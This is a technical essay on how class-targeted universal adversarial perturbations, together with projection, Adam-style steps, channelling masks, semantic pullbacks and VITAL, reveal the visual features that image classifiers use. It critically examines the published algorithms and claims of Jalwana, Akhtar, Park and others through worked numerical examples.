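1. Draw 31 random images and add the seed, which makes a batch of 32.
2. Subtract the current perturbation from each image, and clip any value that falls outside the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target label on each image.
4. Combine the 32 gradients into one, with half the weight on the seed.
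5. Update a running average of the combined gradient and another of its square, and use the two to set the next step.
6. Try the step forwards and backwards, and keep the direction that gives the target label the higher average probability.
7. Project the perturbation so that its ℓ2 norm is at most 10.
8. Stop if the target's average probability over the batch has reached 0.8. Otherwise draw new images and go round again.

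The subtraction is a sign convention. An attack moves the image against the gradient, so the loop can store the gradient and subtract it. The image therefore changes by the negative of the stored array, and displaying the stored array shows that change with light and dark reversed.

The combined gradient is

*g* = ½ ∇*J*(*d*) + ½ δ · mean[∇*J*(*I*)], with δ = ‖∇*J*(*d*)‖₂ / mean[‖∇*J*(*I*)‖₂]

where *d* is the seed, the means run over the other 31 images, and *J* is the loss for the target label. As in the fooling version, δ evens out the lengths of the gradients.

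The running averages come from Adam, a widely used algorithm for training networks. On pass *k*, the loop computes

*m* ← 0.9 *m* + 0.1 *g*

*v* ← 0.999 *v* + 0.001 *g*²

step = [*m* / (1 − 0.9ᵏ)] / √[*v* / (1 − 0.999ᵏ)]

separately for every value in the array. The divisions by 1 − 0.9ᵏ and 1 − 0.999ᵏ correct for the fact that both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. *Adam* (2014) describes the ratio loosely as a signal-to-noise ratio and points out that the scale of the gradients cancels out of it. Suppose one pixel's gradient is always 0.01 while another's alternates between +1 and −1. The first pixel gets a step of 1. The second gets a step of about 0.05, because its running average hovers near zero. What counts is whether the gradient keeps its sign from batch to batch, and its size hardly matters.

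This makes the search faster. In 2019, Akhtar and colleagues tested the two averages on a perturbation from airship to school bus, and each reduced the number of passes needed. Using the averages probably also spreads the perturbation out, since a faint but steady gradient in the background produces as large a step as a strong one on the object. Jalwana and colleagues do find that the perturbation's energy spreads over the whole array, and they introduce channelling to deal with this.

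Trying the step backwards can help because the running averages include gradients from earlier batches and the steps are not small. A small step along the current gradient should not need this check. Jalwana and colleagues say that the check stops a bad batch from misdirecting the search and adds variety to the pictures. The printed algorithm is slightly inconsistent, because it divides the step by its largest entry when it tests the two directions but then adds the undivided step. The fooling version adds the divided step.

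The stopping rule averages the probability over only 32 images, so a batch with unusually high probabilities can end the first stage early. This does little harm because the loop then resumes, with channelling at intervals, and runs until pass 300. Jalwana and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 by looking at the pictures. Higher thresholds tend to give clearer patterns but take longer.

Many of these steps are optional. Park and colleagues used ordinary projected gradient descent, with a fixed learning rate of 2, batches of 128 or 256 images and an ℓ2 limit of 6. They used no seed, running averages or direction check, and still got dog and cat heads, outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms. They found that the choice of learning rate and batch size made little difference to the pictures, provided the rate was not extreme and the loop ran long enough. Their results were less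 consistent outside the ten-class network. On CIFAR-10 the search sometimes produced nothing recognisable for "bird" and "cat", and for the full ImageNet classifier they hand-picked the classes with the clearest pictures.

### Two kinds of projection

To find the nearest perturbation within the limit, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, measure distance by the ℓ2 norm, whichever kind of limit is in use. This gives a short formula in each case. With an ℓ2 limit of η, it is

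*p* ← *p* · min(1, η / ‖*p*‖₂)

and with an ℓ∞ limit of η it is, for each value *pᵢ*,

*pᵢ* ← sign(*pᵢ*) · min(|*pᵢ*|, η)

An ℓ2 projection scales all of a perturbation's values by the same factor, but an ℓ∞ projection clips those whose magnitude exceeds the limit, which changes the perturbation's direction and makes its weak parts stronger relative to the rest. For example, a perturbation with two values, 10 and 1.8, has an ℓ2 norm of about 10.2. An ℓ2 limit of 5 reduces them to 4.9 and 0.9, so the first is still about 5.6 times the second. An ℓ∞ limit of 5 gives 5 and 1.8, a ratio of about 2.8, and an ℓ∞ limit of 1 makes both values 1.

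Park and colleagues found that their ℓ∞ perturbations contained recognisable patterns much like the ℓ2 ones, but the rest of the array had far more energy and a different texture. In the ℓ2 perturbations, the patches with little effect on the classifier were also faint. They explain that all patches count towards the same total under an ℓ2 limit, so changing a useless patch leaves less room to change the useful ones. Under an ℓ∞ limit, changing a useless patch doesn't restrict the others. The ℓ2 limit is therefore better for pictures that people are meant to read.

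### What adding up gradients does

A simple calculation shows how a faint common pattern can emerge from noisy gradients. Suppose each image's gradient at some pixel is the sum of a shared part, which is 0.1 for every image, and an image-specific part, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a typical size of 1. The shared part is then too small to pick out in any single image.

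Averaging 32 images leaves the shared part at 0.1 and cuts the image-specific part to 1/√32, or about 0.18. If the loop adds up 100 such averages, each from new images, the shared part grows to 100 × 0.1 = 10. The image-specific parts partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the number of steps, to about 0.18 × 10 = 1.8.

| Stage | Shared part | Image-specific part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
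| One image | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average of 32 images | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Sum of 100 averages, new images each time | 10 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Sum of 100 averages, all drawn from the same 256 images | 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The last row is closer to what happens in practice. With only 256 images in the base set, each one comes up about a dozen times in 100 batches, so its peculiarities recur. The figure of 6.5 would be exact if an image's gradient were the same each time. In a real network the gradient changes as the perturbation changes, so the true ratio should lie between the last two rows. Running the loop for longer cannot fully replace a larger base set.

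Real gradients seem to have a shared part. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changed CaffeNet's label for each of many photographs, and found that these perturbations lay mostly along a limited number of common directions. A random perturbation built from the 100 most important directions changed the label of 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for a completely random perturbation of the same size.

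But the calculation leaves out an important part of the loop, which recomputes the gradients after every change. In the same study, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also added up perturbations computed separately for each photograph and scaled the sum to various sizes. At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, the sum changed far fewer labels than a universal perturbation, which changed 85%. Part of the difference may be that the separate perturbations were untargeted, so those for different photographs could push toward different labels and cancel, but adding up gradients evidently does not fully explain the universal perturbation's effect.

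### Does repeated projection amplify the pattern?

Jalwana and colleagues say that it does, and that recognisable features appear in the perturbation as a result.

An ℓ2 projection alone cannot amplify one part of a perturbation relative to another. In the worked example, it shrinks the totals of 10 and 1.8 by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 5.7.

In the example, repeating the projection after every step has an unwanted effect. Each projection shrinks everything the loop has added so far, but the next step is added at full size, so old steps count for less than recent ones. The image-specific parts then have fewer steps over which to cancel.

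How much each projection shrinks the existing perturbation depends on the step size relative to the limit. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), which uses projected steps to turn noise into images, has typical settings, with a limit of 40 and a step size of 1. At these settings, a single projection removes at most about 2% of the perturbation that was there before the step.

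In the algorithm that Jalwana and colleagues print, the steps are much larger than the perturbation, whose ℓ2 norm is limited to 10. On the first pass, the two running averages give a step of +1 or −1 at each of the 150,528 values, so the step has a norm of 388. Later steps are shorter, but even if successive gradients had nothing in common, the typical entry would be about 0.23 and the norm about 89. Adding a step of length 89 to a perturbation of length 10 and shrinking the result back to 10 reduces the old perturbation to about a ninth of its former size. After one more pass, only about 1% of it is left.

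If the code matches the printed algorithm, hardly anything builds up in the perturbation, and most of the accumulation happens in the running average of the gradient. With a weight of 0.9 on the past, this average cuts the image-specific part in the worked example to about 0.04 and leaves the shared part at 0.1, a ratio of 2.5. That is a real improvement on a single batch, but less than half the ratio that adding up 100 steps would give. This shortfall could be smaller in practice, because the steps get shorter as the gradients shrink and the code may scale them in a way the printed version omits.

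The large steps also affect the check on direction, which compares the two directions before projection, when the perturbation is several times larger than the limit. The direction that works better at that size may not work better after projection shrinks the perturbation.

The fooling version avoids this problem. Its ℓ2 limit is 4,500 and no entry of a step exceeds 1, so the perturbation can grow for at least 12 passes before projection changes it.

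A better argument for the claim relies on the network being nonlinear. Suppose that a faint nail in the perturbation makes the classifier more sensitive to further nail-like changes. The next gradient will then contain more nail, which makes the classifier more sensitive still. Patterns that reinforce themselves in this way would grow at the expense of those that don't. A similar procedure, power iteration, finds the direction that a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it. The multiplication selects the direction, and the rescaling only stops the numbers from growing out of control. If the same is true here, the network's response amplifies the patterns, and projection helps by keeping the perturbation at a fixed size so that the loop can run for a long time.

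The experiments fit this weaker claim better than the original one. Jalwana and colleagues show a perturbation for "nail" at several stages, and the nails become clearer as the loop continues. But later stages have used more gradients as well as more projections, so we can't tell from the sequence which of the two made the nails clearer.

In 2021, Akhtar and colleagues reported a more direct comparison, using a rival method that trains a second network to generate universal perturbations. The original version let the perturbation grow steadily until it reached a threshold, and relabelled only 10% to 15% of the source images. When they replaced the steady growth with projection, the average success rate on the ImageNet networks was between 56% and 73%. This is good evidence that projection helps to find an effective perturbation of a given size, although they changed the stopping rule at the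 same time. The success rate is also a poor measure of how readable a picture is.

Class features also appeared without projection, in Akhtar and colleagues' runs with no size limit. This is the clearest evidence against a special role for projection. An obvious test is to run the explanation algorithm with the same images and number of passes, with and without projection, then scale the two results to the same size and ask people which one they can identify.

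### The seed is never averaged away

The combined gradient gives a weight of one half to the seed's gradient and one half to the average gradient of the other 31 images. Most of the image-specific parts cancel in that average, but the seed's remain in full, so the seed and the other images don't contribute equally despite the equal weights.

With the numbers from the worked example, each pass contributes a shared part of 0.1, an image-specific part of about 0.09 from the 31 random images, and an image-specific part of 0.5 from the seed. The seed is the same on every pass. If its gradient stayed constant for 100 passes, the shared part would add up to 10, the random images' part to about 0.9, and the seed's part to 50, so the result would mostly reflect the seed.

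The problem persists even after the classifier confidently gives the seed the target label. The seed's loss and gradient are then close to zero, but δ is proportional to the length of the seed's gradient, so the other images' contribution shrinks too and the seed keeps its share.

This is an inference from the formula, and the real problem is probably smaller. The seed's gradient changes whenever the perturbation does, so its peculiarities need not add up in the same direction. The gradient may also contain much more of the class pattern than the example assumes. Park and colleagues replaced the base set with many altered copies of a single photograph, and the resulting perturbations had similar but less pronounced visible features. This suggests that even one image can bring out part of what the network has learned if it is varied enough. In Jalwana and colleagues' method, the seed is varied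 only by adding the perturbation.

The seed is given so much weight to add variety, which plain universal perturbations lack. When Park and colleagues started the search from different points, the pictures for "feline" looked alike, and a penalty meant to make them differ mostly rearranged the same patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had concluded that their own perturbations were varied, because the normalised inner product between any two of them was at most 0.1, where 1 would mean identical patterns. But that measure compares the arrays pixel by pixel, so it can be close to zero for two pictures of the same cat's head in different places. Park and colleagues are right to doubt that it usefully measures variety.

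A lower weight on the seed would be easy to try. At 1/32, the seed would count as much as any other image in the batch. If the features of the target class became clearer and the pictures more alike, that would confirm that the seed had been adding variety but reducing information about the class.

### How large the limits are

Published limits on perturbation size range from 6 to 4,500, mainly because some researchers measure brightness from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255. Multiplying the limits for the 0-to-1 scale by 255 makes them comparable with the rest. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, dividing an ℓ2 limit by √150,528 (about 388) gives the root-mean-square change allowed per value, though a few values can change much more.

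| Source | ℓ2 limit | Brightness scale | Typical change, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 6 | 0–1 | 3.9 |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 2,000 | 0–255 | 5.2 |
| Jalwana and colleagues, standard classifiers | 10 | 0–1 | 6.6 |
| Akhtar and colleagues, fooling version | 4,500 | 0–255 | 11.6 |
| *Image Synthesis*, generating pictures | 40 | 0–1 | 26 |
| *Image Synthesis*, turning one image into another | 60 | 0–1 | 39 |

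The ℓ2 limit of 10 appears to assume brightness values from 0 to 1, the range to which the algorithm clips its images. Anyone who reimplements the method with brightness from 0 to 255 needs a limit of about 2,550. Jalwana and colleagues say they kept the limit comparable to earlier work, and 2,550 is close to the ℓ2 limit of 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, but it was an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit of 10 on that scale would change each value by about a fortieth of one brightness step, which is far too little. For robust classifiers, Jalwana and colleagues also take the limits of 40 and 60 from *Image Synthesis*, which make sense only on the 0–1 scale.

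The perturbations are small and would be faint if added to a photograph at their real size. The "nail" pictures look bold in print because the researchers magnify the perturbations before displaying them.

### Removing the limit

The runs with no size limit, for pairs such as German shepherd to ostrich, used the fooling algorithm of Akhtar and colleagues and omitted only the projection. They still had a single source class and a term to protect the other classes, so the target's features can appear without projection or a mixed set of images.

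The perturbations that turned airships and school buses into space shuttles were part of a larger experiment on how MobileNet-V2 divides the space of possible images. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, and a label's classification region is the set of points that the classifier gives that label. Akhtar and colleagues took five classes of vehicle, with 965 training photographs each, and turned each class into each of the others. They treated the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation as the distance the source class had to move. The table gives these norms averaged over three runs, with pixel values on the 0–255 scale.

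| Source | To space shuttle | To steam locomotive | To airship | To school bus | To lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | – | 4,364 | 4,118 | 4,679 | 5,039 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,407 | – | 4,955 | 5,845 | 5,680 |
| Airship | 3,586 | 3,993 | – | 3,930 | 3,938 |
| School bus | 7,449 | 6,323 | 6,587 | – | 5,977 |
| Lifeboat | 5,290 | 5,173 | 5,122 | 5,691 | – |

Even with no limit, the perturbations stayed fairly small. The smallest changed each value by about 9 out of 255 and the largest by about 19.

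The distance was 3,930 for turning airships into school buses and 6,587 for the reverse. Repeated runs differed by much less than this, so the asymmetry is real. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the region for "airship" is a compact blob, whose images can move together towards other regions, while the region for "school bus" is flat and widely spread.

The distances don't imply that the regions have any particular shape. Suppose a classifier has a single input and answers "airship" below 0 and "school bus" above it. If the airship photographs lie at −1 and the school buses at +2, an airship has to move by 1 to change its label and a school bus by 2. The two regions have the same shape, and the distances differ only because the school buses lie farther from the boundary.

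The table fits this simpler explanation because the lengths depend mostly on the source. Perturbations average about 3,900 for airships and 6,600 for school buses, whatever the target. In a model that adds one number for the source and one for the target, the spread is about 2,900 between sources and about 560 between targets. One possible reason is that an airship usually appears against an empty sky, so little in the image competes with the perturbation, while a school bus is large, colourful and detailed. Testing airships photographed in front of buildings would show whether the background matters.

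The norm is also an imperfect measure of distance. The loop follows a winding path and stops once it reaches 95% success, without searching for the shortest perturbation that works. The classifier has to predict the target class for nearly all the source photographs, so the hardest ones strongly affect the perturbation's length. Protecting other classes can increase that length further.

Akhtar and colleagues also cite as evidence what they call label hopping, the sequence of labels the classifier assigned while the perturbation was being computed. Most of these labels were other vehicles, so they conclude that the regions of related classes lie close together. That is plausible, but every source and target in the experiment was a vehicle, so there was nothing to compare the result with. If they are right, perturbations from one animal to another should pass mainly through animal labels,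 and those from an animal to a vehicle should show where the labels change from one group to the other.

The exceptions occurred when the target was "school bus", where less closely related labels also appeared. In 2019 Akhtar and colleagues said this confirmed that the school bus region is widely spread. By 2021 they said only that it was in line with the hypothesis, which is the right wording. A half-formed school bus might be little more than yellow patches and dark stripes, which a classifier could match to many other labels. Their hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with an idea from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who suspect that universal perturbations most easily reach labels with large regions. If "school bus" had an unusually wide region, it should be easy to reach, but in the additive model it is the hardest of the five targets by a small margin.

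Measuring the shape of a region would take a different experiment, starting from many individual photographs and finding how far each can move in many directions before its label changes. In a compact region, the distances would be similar in most directions. In a flat one, they would be short in some directions and long in others. A single perturbation for a whole class gives only one direction and one length, which isn't enough to tell whether the region is compact or flat.

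## Channelling the perturbation into the regions that excite the network

Channelling is meant to remove the faint texture that the loop leaves around whatever shapes emerge. Jalwana and colleagues multiply the perturbation by a mask computed from the classifier's response to the perturbation.

### Building the mask

A convolutional network slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a coarse map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The deepest layers have hundreds of channels, many of which respond to complex patterns such as eyes or wheels. Channelling has six steps:

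1. Feed the perturbation to the convolutional layers.
2. Average all the channels of the last layer, which leaves one number for each cell of the map.
3. Find a cut-off with Otsu's method.
4. Set the cells above the cut-off to 5 and the rest to 0.
5. Enlarge this grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells.
6. Multiply the perturbation by the enlarged grid, value by value, and clip the result to the valid range.

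The first round comes once the loop has reached its target probability, and others follow every 50 passes until pass 300.

Nobuyuki Otsu published the method in step 3 in 1979 as a way to divide an image into dark and light pixels. It tries every possible cut-off and picks the one that separates the two groups best. If a cut-off puts a share *w*₀ of the cells in the low group, with average μ₀, and a share *w*₁ in the high group, with average μ₁, its score is

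*w*₀*w*₁(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The score rises as the averages move apart, and falls if one group contains hardly any cells.

Suppose the last layer gives a map of 3 by 3 cells. The central cell might have an activation of 1.4 in one channel and 0.4 in another, which average to 0.9. The left half of this table gives invented averages for all nine cells, and the right half gives the resulting mask.

| Map | | | Mask | | |
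|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

There are five possible places to cut:

| Cut between | Cells below | Average below | Cells above | Average above | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 4 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 6 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
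| 0.7 and 0.8 | 7 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 8 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.031 |

The third cut has the highest score, so three cells survive.

Jalwana and colleagues chose the factor of 5 by trial, but other factors can give much the same result. Suppose the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 10, spread evenly over the nine cells. Keeping three cells and multiplying them by 5 gives a norm of about 29, which the next projection shrinks back to 10. If the step in between is small, the remaining values end up about 1.7 times their size before channelling. Any factor above 1.7 would have the same effect.

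If the steps are as large as the printed algorithm implies, they overwrite even the strengthened perturbation within a few passes, and the background can easily return before the next round. Yet Akhtar and colleagues describe the finished patterns as well localised. Perhaps the code uses smaller steps or applies the mask again at the end. The classifier's gradients may also keep rebuilding the pattern where it is already strong.

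### What determines the mask

None of the six steps uses the target label. The mask keeps whatever excites the last layer most, so anything in the picture that is specific to one class must come from the objective that produced the perturbation. Suppose one channel responds to fur, another responds to metal, and the target is "nail". A cell with activations of 1.0 for fur and 0.2 for metal averages 0.6, while a cell with 0 for fur and 0.8 for metal averages 0.4. The mask could keep the fur and erase the metal.

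A class activation map avoids this by weighting each channel by its contribution to a chosen class. If the weights for "nail" are −1 for fur and 2 for metal, the first cell scores −0.6 and the second 1.6. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, used such maps to restrict perturbations made for single images. When they allowed changes only in the region that mattered most for the image's true label, the attack needed a much larger perturbation because, they explain, the region that matters for the target label lies elsewhere. In their example of turning a flatworm into a knot, the largest change in any small block of the image rose from 0.25 to 1.2.

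Xu and colleagues had more success with a mask based on measured effects. They removed the perturbation from one block at a time and recorded how far the logits of the true and target labels moved. By keeping only the blocks with large effects, they could make the attack more effective while changing far fewer pixels, without a larger perturbation. Measuring only the target's logit in this way, and averaging over many images, would produce a mask for channelling that depends on the target.

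Another weakness is that Otsu's method finds a cut-off whenever the cells are not all identical. Dividing every value in the example by 100 and adding 0.5 makes the map almost uniform, with values from 0.501 to 0.509, but the mask stays the same. A picture with a clear shape on an empty background is therefore no evidence that the classifier responded mainly to that shape.

The mask is also coarse. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, the final map in many networks is 7 by 7, so one cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A mask of 49 cells can't trace the outline of a nail, so any fine detail must come from the perturbation itself. The match between a cell and its block is also only approximate, because each cell responds to a much larger area of the input.

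The pseudocode also appears to treat the perturbation's sign inconsistently. The loop subtracts the perturbation from the images, but channelling feeds it to the network without reversing its sign. If so, the mask records the network's response to a negative of the pattern that changes the labels. The pattern itself might produce a similar mask, since its outlines are in the same places, but a filter that responds to a bright spot on a dark background won't necessarily respond to a dark spot on a bright one. The pseudocode also doesn't rescale the perturbation, so the network would receive an almost uniform input. The actual code may deal with both problems.

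Anyone reimplementing the method should compute the mask both ways and compare the results. They also have to choose the "valid range" in step 6. Pixel values in the images run from 0 to 1, but clipping a perturbation to that range would set all its negative values to 0, so −1 to 1 makes more sense.

Neither of the group's two explanation papers tests the mask separately. Both show a perturbation for "nail" before and after channelling, but the "after" picture also had 100 more passes of the loop. Park and colleagues obtained recognisable shapes without a mask, so channelling is not essential. To measure its contribution, one could run the loop for the same number of passes with the real mask, with no mask, and with the real mask moved to the wrong place, then ask viewers to name the class. If the misplaced mask worked as well as the real one, the benefit would come from concentrating the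 perturbation, regardless of where.

### Drawing the pattern to a chosen place

Jalwana and colleagues also found a way to control where the pattern appears. They replaced the same 64-by-64 square in every image, including the seed, with a uniform patch of the images' average pixel value. They computed perturbations for "centipede" on VGG-16 with the patch in three random positions. Each time, the centipede features appeared mainly in or near the patch, although the patch covers about 8% of the image.

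Their explanation is that identical pixels make the gradients of different images point the same way. The gradients add up inside the patch and partly cancel elsewhere, and channelling then removes the weaker areas. But a blank patch also has no edges or textures to compete with the perturbation, and this could produce the same result even if the gradients agreed no better there than elsewhere. Replacing the uniform patch with the same detailed texture in every image would help separate the two explanations, since the pixels would still be identical but no longer blank.

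Jalwana and colleagues take the similar features in all three positions as further evidence that the network's representation matches human perception. This is weak evidence, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and should produce similar features wherever the pattern forms. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a feature's position can depend on the base images, which Weng and colleagues' "goose" patterns also suggest.

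### Changing the backward calculation

Channelling cleans up a perturbation after noisy gradients have spread it over the whole array. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) instead change how the signal travels back from the label to the pixels. They call the results semantic pullbacks, and the method is also known as excitation pullbacks.

Most convolutional networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Calculating the gradient involves working backwards through the network, and any ReLU that output zero for the image blocks the signal. Suppose one filter detects an ostrich's neck and another its beak. If the neck filter's output is just above zero and the beak filter's is just below, the gradient includes the neck and omits the beak, though a tiny change in the image could reverse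 this.

Satkiewicz and colleagues leave the gates alone when the network classifies an image, so its answers don't change. Only in the backward calculation do they replace each gate's 0 or 1 with

Φ(*z* / 0.6)

where *z* is the number that reaches the gate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At *z* = 0.3 the gate passes 69% of the signal instead of all of it, and at *z* = −0.3 it passes 31% instead of none. At *z* = −3 it still passes practically nothing. The idea is to approximate the average gate over many slightly different images. They soften max-pooling in a similar way, since this operation keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood and discards close runners-up.

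To make a picture, they start from a photograph and take a few steps in the direction of the softened signal, recalculating it each time. After ten steps towards "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostriches. Ordinary gradients with the same settings mostly give noise. The method uses standard classifiers and single images, with no mask, so recognisable features do not require a large base set. But the changes may be much larger than in Jalwana and colleagues' method. Ten steps of length 20 can add up to an ℓ2 norm of 200, compared with that method's limit of 10, although the two figures may refer to different brightness scales.

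Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the two kinds of step on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using five steps. Infidelity measures how badly the resulting array predicts changes in the classifier's output when the image changes, so lower is better. Focus uses mosaics of several photographs and measures how much of the array's weight falls on the photographs of the right class, so higher is better. The last two columns measure how similar the array for one class is to the array for another class chosen at random.

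| Network | Infidelity, gradient | Infidelity, pullback | Focus, gradient | Focus, pullback | Similarity, gradient | Similarity, pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.5 | 5.4 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| VGG-11 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| PVT (a transformer) | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Infidelity falls sharply on all three networks. The rise in similarity may be a problem, because pictures of different classes should differ. Satkiewicz and colleagues reasonably reply that classes share visual features. Noise can also produce low similarity, since two noisy arrays seldom resemble each other. But softened gates also let through signals from filters that were closed for the image, and some of those filters may serve many classes.

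For the same reason, the method is better suited to showing what a classifier could respond to than what it used on a particular photograph, which is appropriate for explaining a class. An obvious next step would be to use the softened signal in the universal loop.

### Matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that the problem is the usual objective of raising a class's score as far as possible. An image made this way tends to repeat the same feature, because each copy adds to the score. VITAL instead generates a whole image that excites the network about as much as real photographs of the class do.

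VITAL records each channel's activations for a set of reference photographs, sorts them by size and averages the sorted lists. It then adjusts the generated image until its own sorted activations match those averages. Suppose a channel has activations of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 at three places in the generated image, and the reference values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. VITAL pairs the values in order of size, so the activations at the three places should move to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The loss is the average squared difference, about 0.047 here. A channel that responds strongly in three places in real photographs should respond strongly in about three places in the generated image, so a dozen copies of a nail would raise the loss.

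The sorting ignores where each activation occurs, so this single-channel loss does not favour images in which a dog's ear is next to its eye. This may explain the difficulty with complex spatial arrangements that Görgün and colleagues acknowledge in VITAL.

For neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues add a form of channelling that depends on the target. A neuron that detects ears might be active on photographs in which other channels respond to grass, and channelling by the average activation would keep the grass. They instead use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a neuron's output among the earlier activations that contributed to it, and multiply each activation by its share. The grass then has little weight, even if it strongly excites other channels.

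VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than those from earlier methods. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly classified 67% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50 classes, compared with 69% of real photographs, 30% of DeepInversion's pictures and 13% of MACO's. Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate and describe pictures. In one part of the study, participants described unlabelled pictures in their own words, and a language model compared their descriptions with the class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. This part of the study is close to a recognition test, which the papers on channelled perturbations lack.

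However, VITAL gives up the main advantage of those perturbations because its reference images for a class are photographs of that class. If a nail appears, its shape may come from the photographs by way of the network's activations, which can preserve much that the final decision ignores, including typical backgrounds. A recognisable picture therefore shows that the network retains enough information to draw a nail, but not that it uses this information to choose the label.

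### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token, so it has no final convolutional map to average. Attention layers combine information across the tokens, and most of these classifiers compute the prediction from an additional class token. With patches of this size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid, so a mask made from them would have four times as many cells as a 7-by-7 map.

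The nearest equivalent of averaging the channels is measuring the length of each token vector, which *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) uses to estimate a patch's importance. Like the channel average, this length doesn't depend on the target label. To get a mask that does, one could apply the classifier's final layer to each patch token separately and record the target's logit.

But Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found that such maps are sometimes reversed. They measured how often the patches on an object scored higher for its class, on average, than the patches in the background. This was true of 98.4% of photographs for a standard ViT-B/16 classifier, but only 6.4% for the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, 1.4% for the small model DeiT-S/16, and between 2% and 5% for CLIP's image encoders. The reversed classifiers were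 still accurate, so an accurate classifier may not produce a usable map.

With one of these models, channelling would erase the object and strengthen the background. One should therefore check a token map on photographs in which the object's position is known before using it as a mask. Schaffer and colleagues usually take the map from the layer before the last, because in most of these classifiers training never affects the patch tokens of the last layer. Even at that layer, a single check may not be enough, because in one large model, DINOv2-L/14, the maps were reversed for animals and barely distinguished other objects from the background.

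Neither of the newer methods needs such a map. VITAL works on transformers by matching their activations, and CLIP recognised 68% of the pictures VITAL made for the large model ViT-L/16, compared with 65% of real photographs. Pullbacks treat the attention pattern as fixed during the backward calculation, whereas an ordinary gradient also includes the effect of changing that pattern. Satkiewicz and colleagues found that pullbacks improved 13 of 20 comparisons on the transformer PVT and worsened five. On the two convolutional networks, pullbacks improved 33 of 40.

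## Other ways to restrict a perturbation

Besides using a size limit, a varied base set or an activation mask, researchers have kept perturbations from turning into noise by restricting their direction, their effect inside the network, their level of detail and their position. Some of these restrictions need only the classifier and some photographs. Others depend on a second classifier or an image-generating model, and part of the resulting picture may then come from that additional model.

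### A few shared directions

One option is to allow only mixtures of a few fixed patterns. If the columns of a matrix *Q* hold these patterns, each with length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the nearest allowed perturbation to *p* is

*QQ*ᵀ*p*

For example, suppose an image has three pixels and the only allowed pattern is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The perturbation (1, 2, 3) overlaps with it by 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.2, so it becomes 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 0). The largest change, to the third pixel, disappears, whereas an ℓ2 size limit would have shrunk all three changes in proportion.

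Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for patterns shared by the perturbations for different photographs. They scaled each perturbation to length 1, made the perturbations the columns of a matrix, and used a singular value decomposition to turn the matrix into an ordered list of perpendicular patterns. The first pattern accounts for as much of the columns as any single pattern can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The amount each pattern accounted for fell much faster down the list than it did for random arrays. They also tested random mixtures of the top 100 patterns, but the test had no target label, so it doesn't show whether any pattern belongs to a particular class.

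*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses a layer inside the network to find such patterns. The layer's Jacobian is a table of how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel. A version of power iteration on this table finds the pattern that changes the outputs most for its size. This calculation doesn't use a label either, so there is no reason for a particular class to appear in the pattern.

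Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected patterns to classes by studying the boundary between each class and its nearest rival. They located points on this boundary, measured how sharply it bends there in each direction, and averaged the results over many images. Moving images along the directions in which the boundary bends most one way pushed them into the class, and moving them along those in which it bends most the other way pushed them out. Directions in which the boundary is flat had hardly any effect. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, adding a faint diamond pattern to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same pattern had this effect on almost any other image.

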